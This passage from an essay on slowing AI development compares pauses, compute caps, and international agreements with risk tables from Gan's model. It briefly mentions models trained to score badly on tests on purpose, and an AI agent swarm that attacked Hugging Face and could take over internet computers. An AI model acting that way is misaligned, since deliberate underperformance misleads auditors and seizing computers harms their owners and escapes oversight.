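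As a stopgap, Westover would use a six-month waiting period, a limit on research compute, or both. Neither requires anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. The two posts agree more than their titles suggest, since both argue that governments should eventually consider risk. Westover's case for starting with simpler rules is strong if takeoff could begin within a year or two, because that leaves little time to develop a reliable science of risk assessment.

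People who prefer simple rules disagree about which one to use. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic favours blocking the internal use of new models over moving compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a colleague reply that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay on using new models has more effect later in takeoff. They think the two are close enough that if one is much easier to pass, advocates should push for that one. Tadepalli also favours limits on research compute, having found that growth in compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

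All of these rules slow research itself. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that a rule that only delays training runs creates a "software overhang", another name for an algorithmic overhang. In the example of a one-year pause, a full year of stored methods shortened the remaining takeoff by another four months.

### How the pause ends

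AI Impacts points out that a limit causes a sudden rise only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it. Planning how a pause ends is therefore as important as planning how it begins.

In Gan's scenario, the leader spends half its compute on capability research before pausing, and its total compute quadruples during a one-year pause. A rule limiting capability research to 12.5% of compute after the pause would give it the same amount of compute as before, so the leader would resume at its old pace with no catch-up growth. The equivalent limit would be 25% after a six-month pause and about 3% after a two-year pause.

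The next table applies Gan's equations to three ways of ending the pause. In the middle one, the limit starts at 12.5%, rises to 25% after six months and ends after a year. Speeds are relative to the leader's speed at the same capability without a pause.

| How the limit ends | Months left in takeoff | Speed on resuming | Speed at the end of takeoff | Months in the upper half of the capability scale |
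|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses at once | 11.2 | 2× | 1.4× | 2.1 |
| Rises in two steps | 14.4 | 1× | 1.6× | 1.7 |
| Stays at 12.5% | 18.0 | 1× | 1× | 2.9 |

The steps delay the end of takeoff by about three months and prevent a jump on the first day, but they make the leader faster at the end, when its models are most dangerous. When the last limit ends, the leader has 16 times as much compute as it had before the pause, and it can suddenly use its full share for research. If the steps follow a fixed calendar, a gradual ending can therefore be worse than a sudden one in the most dangerous months.

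*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that a government can raise and lower, because nobody can predict exactly when the critical period will come. In Gan's example, a regulator with this flexibility could hold the limit at 12.5% through the last few months of takeoff.

A company that pauses alone may have to resume before its rivals overtake it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that ends if other developers don't join it. In the meantime, the company moves its staff to alignment and products. If it allows three months to see whether they join, its compute grows by about 40% at OpenAI's recent pace, so the overhang stays small. Deciding whether others have really joined is hard, and Irving admits that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

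### Limits that rise with safety

OpenAI, one of the leading developers, has proposed its own version of a limit that rises in steps. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's abilities grew.

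An agreement could raise a limit on capability in small steps, with each step tied to safety instead of a date. This would also restrict how much of a stock, such as chips, developers could use at once. A developer with many chips might race from one limit to the next, but it would have to stop there. Small steps would therefore prevent a large jump even after a long wait, provided that developers could measure capability and didn't abandon the agreement.

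Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as a measure. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a pretrained model is choosing between when it predicts the next word fragment, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

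Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures. Each company tests its models on different private code, so scores from different companies aren't comparable. Anthropic's figures show how much capability later training can add without changing the loss. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

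Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Developers would keep raising capability while staying under the limit, and would also build up an overhang of chips and methods for the next large pretraining run.

A broader test could avoid some of these problems. The AI Futures Project suggests an index such as Epoch AI's, with some private tests to make cheating harder. Developers might still train models to score badly on purpose, so auditors would have to check both training and scores. Kaplan's post also discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Altman and Brockman's essay doesn't name anyone to check compliance.

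### Why a long joint pause needs limits on compute

If the United States and China both paused, neither would fall behind as long as both complied. Each would still need enough time to respond if the other cheated. Gan measures this with the catch-up time, which here means how many months a follower would need to reach the level at which the leader paused if the follower secretly resumed research.

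The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because the follower's compute keeps growing. The first three figures below are Gan's, and the last two extend the same equations.

| Time since the joint pause began | Months the follower would need to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 1 year | 8.6 |
| 2 years | 5.7 |
| 3 years | About 3.5 |
| 5 years | About 1.1 |

The capability gap is the same in every row, so a government that watched only the two countries' best models would see no change. Suppose inspectors need ten months to detect cheating. Ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, it will overtake the leader before the inspectors notice.

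More inspection can make up for a shorter response time, but it costs more. In Gan's model of an agreement, both countries are willing to pay for enough inspection only while the response time is at least 6.9 months, which is the case for about the first 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this period to about 32 months, and a verified commitment to matching safety research extends it to about 25. No evidence supports the values that Gan gives to each country's gains and losses, so these dates are only illustrations, but the response time shrinks whatever those values are.

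Limiting compute would address the cause of the overhang. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing when the pause began, the same equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause. This would require limits on new chips as well as inspections of existing ones. It would also leave less compute available for a race if the agreement failed.

The problem is serious for Plan A, the international agreement that the AI Futures Project describes in its scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited ones. Five years of compute growth would shorten the response time under Plan A too, although the 1.1 months in the table is not a forecast for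 it, because its pause starts at a much higher capability than Gan's.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the "dry tinder" of unused compute. If each country expects to lose its chips when the agreement breaks down, it can't count on using them for a very fast takeoff, so it has less to gain from cheating.

The threat would work only if both governments believed it and inspectors had found nearly all the chips. A country with a secret data centre might gain if the agreement broke down and everyone else's chips were destroyed. The AI Futures Project calls such hidden capacity "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting it now. Destroying chips also wouldn't erase the methods or models developers had already created, and a false alarm could be extremely expensive.

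*AI 2040* also proposes modifying data centres so that they can only run models, not train them. Countries could then keep serving customers during the pause without being able to switch the same chips quickly to training. The chips could still run models that do AI research, so inspectors would still need to know what the models were doing.

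## Total risk when the leader pauses and a rival does not

When the leader pauses alone, its rival keeps building stronger models, which can also cause a catastrophe and may have had less safety work. A leader that tries to minimize only the danger from its own models can therefore make a serious mistake. In an example from Gan, a country with no foreign rival would do best to put a constant 0.06% of its compute into capability research, which would leave a 6% probability of catastrophe. But after about 13.6 months, a follower would overtake a country moving that slowly, and would then go through the most dangerous part of takeoff in its own way.

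### Two countries in one model

Gan's two-country model adds the danger from the follower's models to the earlier example, in which the follower is six months behind and needs a year to catch up with a stopped leader. The follower never slows down. The same formula for state and step hazard applies to both countries' models once they reach the start of takeoff, but the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's usual rate. The danger from both countries ends when either country finishes takeoff.

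Gan adds the two countries' cumulative hazards to get the total risk. In a race, the follower adds about 0.22 to the leader's 1.386, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 80%. Gan attributes each catastrophe to the country whose models cause it first.

| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader's models | From the follower's models | Total if both countries go on until they finish |
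|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, moves research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, gives all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Keeps its pace, raises safety from 5% to 25% of compute | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
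| Uses 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Delays the use of new models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

A 12-month pause with safety research lowers total risk from 80% to 29%. If both countries paused, the total would be 27%, so the follower's refusal to join adds only two percentage points. In the model, the follower's AI systems stay below the level at which they become dangerous for the whole year, and the follower catches up with the leader only at the end. The leader then resumes at twice its normal speed and quickly pulls away. In this case the overhang makes the world safer, because the leader's extra chips keep the follower from coming close again.

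The leader can't repeat this by pausing for longer, because the follower moves ahead after 12 months. A leader that waits until then has no margin for error. A joint pause can last longer, and total risk falls to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36.

Most of the benefit of the lone pause comes from safety research. If the leader gives all its compute to customers instead, total risk is 71%. The leader would do better not to pause and to move compute from customers to safety research, which gives a total risk of 57%.

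### Rules that slow the leader late

If one ignores the follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, and a delay before researchers may use new models lowers it to 68%. But when the follower races, both rules raise the total risk, to 97% under the ceiling and 87% under the delay.

Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when every month is dangerous. The follower nearly catches up during those months, but with much less safety knowledge. Under the ceiling, the gap narrows at its closest point to 1.5 months, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower's models then account for almost half of the total risk, compared with about a sixth in a race.

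A constant limit on research adds most of its delay early, when neither country's models are very dangerous. With 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, total risk is 41%. If the capability share is cut to 0.85%, roughly the least that keeps the leader in front, takeoff lasts 47 months and total risk rises to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower. If safety research stays at 5% of compute, even the best constant share for capability research, 2.5%, results in a total risk of 57%.

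These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's preference for gaining time late in takeoff. That preference makes sense for the leader's own models, but the group notes that if protection against theft and copying is weak, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower capability levels, where rivals have less to take. This exception applies to Gan's follower, which initially gets most of its progress from the leader.

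The AI Futures Project would also relax the ceiling if China accelerated, whereas Gan's leader keeps to it throughout. The 97% figure is a good argument against setting a ceiling with only one country in mind and never revising it, but a weaker one against a ceiling that regulators adjust as the rival approaches.

### A rival that does its own research

The lone pause works so well in Gan's main example partly because the follower does research at only 0.13 times the leader's speed. Parrack's compute estimates imply that China's speed is about 0.53 times the leader's. A new calculation with Gan's equations shows how much the follower's speed changes the result.

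The simplest case is a follower that has half the leader's compute and copies nothing from the leader. Its research speed is 0.71 times the leader's, which is just enough to repeat the leader's full-speed path six months late. It reaches the paused leader's level in month 6 and would finish takeoff in month 24. A leader that pauses for 12 months still finishes first, in month 23. By then, however, the follower has covered almost four fifths of the capability scale with half the usual safety research.

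The total risk is then about 75%, only slightly lower than the 79% risk of racing the same follower. A six-month pause, which ends just as the follower catches up, gives a total risk of about 60%. Against a stronger rival, the leader can lose most of the benefit of a pause by pausing for too long.

With a research speed of 0.53, a 12-month pause leaves a total risk of roughly 40%. The follower is ahead from about month 7 to month 16, but the leader then passes it and finishes well before it. The follower's temporary lead has little effect on total risk because both countries' AI systems are fairly weak at that stage. The follower could still do serious harm if it used its lead for something the model leaves out, such as a cyberattack or military coercion.

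Suppose a leading company pauses for a year when a rival with equal compute is three months behind. In the same equations, the leader would have finished takeoff in month 18 without the pause. With the pause, the rival finishes in month 19, while the leader would finish in month 23. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only one month, and the outcome depends mostly on how careful the rival is.

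### If finishing first doesn't end the danger

The low totals depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example through a "defensive intervention". The leader might use its AI to defend against the follower's, share safety methods that the follower adopts, or force the follower to stop. Any of these would require the leader to have its own AI firmly under control. Forcing a nuclear-armed country to stop would also be extremely dangerous, and the follower's AI might be only slightly weaker than the leader's.

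Gan also calculates the total risk if each country continues until it completes its own takeoff. The risk is then 99% for a race and 94% if the leader pauses for 12 months. Even a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% under the first-to-finish assumption. The leader's research protects its own models, but the follower still completes takeoff with half as much safety research.

The follower's own safety work makes a large difference here, as does its willingness to use the leader's methods.

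| If both countries go on until they finish | Follower learns at half the leader's usual rate | Follower learns at the leader's usual rate | Follower learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

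Sharing safety methods barely helps in a race, because the leader hasn't had time to learn enough. Sharing them after a pause halves the risk. A paused leader therefore has a strong reason to publish its methods, provided they don't also help the follower build stronger models.

Nobody knows how likely it is that the first country to finish will end the danger. If the chance is one half, pausing lowers the total risk from about 90% to about 62%. That 28-point reduction compares with 51 points under Gan's assumption and 5 points if finishing first changes nothing. Pausing carries less risk than racing whatever the chance is. But if the chance is below about two in five, the leader would lower the risk further by slowing down to a 0.85% research share, which gives a total risk of 67% under either assumption. The two countries would then finish at about the same time, after the follower has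 had nearly four years for safety research.

### Lower starting risk and weaker safety research

The leader's 75% risk in a full-speed takeoff is a pessimistic starting point. Gan reports that if that risk were 25%, the total risk for a two-country race would be 28%. All the hazards would then be about a fifth as large. If safety research stayed as productive as before, a lone 12-month pause would leave a total of about 7%, and the rule with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety would leave about 10%. Delaying new models would still raise the total to about a third.

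The pause would therefore reduce risk by about 21 percentage points instead of 51. That is still a large benefit, but the downsides of pausing would matter more in comparison, including the chance that a hostile government gets ahead. At a starting risk of 5%, people who mainly fear that outcome could reasonably oppose a pause by the leader alone, even if they accepted the rest of the model.

Safety research may also be less productive than Gan assumes. If it is only a quarter as productive, the best-timed one-year pause leaves a 54% risk even without a rival. A rival can only add to that risk, so pausing alone would remove at most about half as much risk as in the main example.

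In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models the rival as a deadline. The leader may reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, which gives it 30 months for the whole takeoff. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly ceiling allows, so the leader has to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes about 17 of the 30 months even if all compute goes to safety. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as assumed, or a government has to give up either the ceiling or the deadline.

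### The dispute over stopping alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down without halting. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that, with current models to study, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet.

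In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Gan's results support part of this position. In the model, a leader can roughly halve the total risk by slowing down, without stopping, and doing much more safety research, but a late slowdown can do harm. The results can't settle Amodei's concern about authoritarian states, because Gan counts any takeoff without a catastrophe as safe, whichever country finishes first. Someone who fears an authoritarian victory has to add that danger separately.

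Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, disagrees that domestic measures can make the risk very small. The group thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. It would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, the United States would resume only as fast as it had to in order not to lose, and would also try to slow China down.

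Gan's main example supports the case for an agreement, since total risk is 29% with a lone pause and 2.3% with a three-year joint pause. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow a domestic slowdown even without a treaty, because China also wants AI to be safe. Gan's model leaves out this possibility and the opposite one, that China would take the opportunity to speed up.

China may not see an American slowdown as a sign of good faith. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw the American debate as a dispute over how to contain China. Amodei's combination of a slower pace and strict export controls easily fits that interpretation. A full stop to research might be more convincing, but it would also put the United States at a greater disadvantage if China didn't respond.

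Others think that pausing alone gives away the lead. Qi, citing Reuters, reported that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar argument about companies. A company needs a lead to be able to take precautions such as extra monitoring or delays after a dangerous incident. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would make an immediate pause look premature.

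In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes people who want companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals overtook them.

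Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects that this amounts to an openly nationalist race, because both groups speed up on the grounds that they are the good side. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), also rejects Alexander's argument, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear because Alexander still supports a global pause.

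Decker's argument is strong when a company's rivals have as much compute as it does, because a year's pause then delays the end of takeoff by only about a month. It is much weaker for a country whose rival has far fewer chips. Parrack thinks the United States can move more slowly for this reason. Its compute advantage also lets it run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military.

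Plan C has a different weakness. The leader uses up its lead late, when the follower's models may also be dangerous, and Gan's results for rules that slow the leader late are discouraging. A late pause would be a good bet only if the company were well ahead and had excellent security.

A conditional pause avoids much of the downside that Decker describes, because the company resumes if nobody joins it. Irving adds that a company can define such a pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. In the example of two equal companies, the pausing company would lose its whole lead in about two and a half months, so it would have to decide quickly whether anyone was joining.

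### When the overhang counts against a pause

Security can change total risk considerably. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They think copying model outputs deserves particular attention among the ways China benefits from American AI, because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce. In Gan's main example, halving diffusion lowers the total risk after a 12-month pause from 29% to 25%. It also lets the leader pause about three months longer, which lowers the total to 18%.

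Total risk also depends on the length of takeoff. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, a race carries a total risk of 87%, and the best pause by the leader alone lowers this to 49%. The follower still catches up in about 12 months, so the leader can pause for only a third of the length of takeoff instead of two thirds. The best time to start is month 14.8, which is still early in terms of danger because progress is so slow at first that the leader has covered less than a tenth of the capability scale by then.

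The table uses Gan's first-to-finish assumption and a 75% starting risk.

| Condition | When the overhang helps or matters little | When the overhang counts against pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early pause: the leader waits with weak models, then uses its extra chips to pull away from the follower | Late pause: the follower draws level at a dangerous level of capability, and little of takeoff is left for the extra chips to shorten |
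| Safety work | The leader moves its research compute to safety: the total falls from 80% to 29% | The leader only serves customers: the total falls to 71%, and a faster rise could cancel even that gain if danger grows steeply with speed |
| Security | Tight: the follower has less to copy and can't steal the leader's unused methods | Loose: the follower can steal those methods and use them while the leader is still paused |
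| Rival's compute | Small: the leader's extra chips soon put it back in front | Large: with half the leader's compute, the rival gets through most of takeoff before the leader finishes, and a 12-month pause leaves about 75% |
| Length of takeoff | Short: a 12-month pause adds a lot to the time for safety research | Long: the leader's extra chips win back most of the delay, and the best lone pause leaves 49% |
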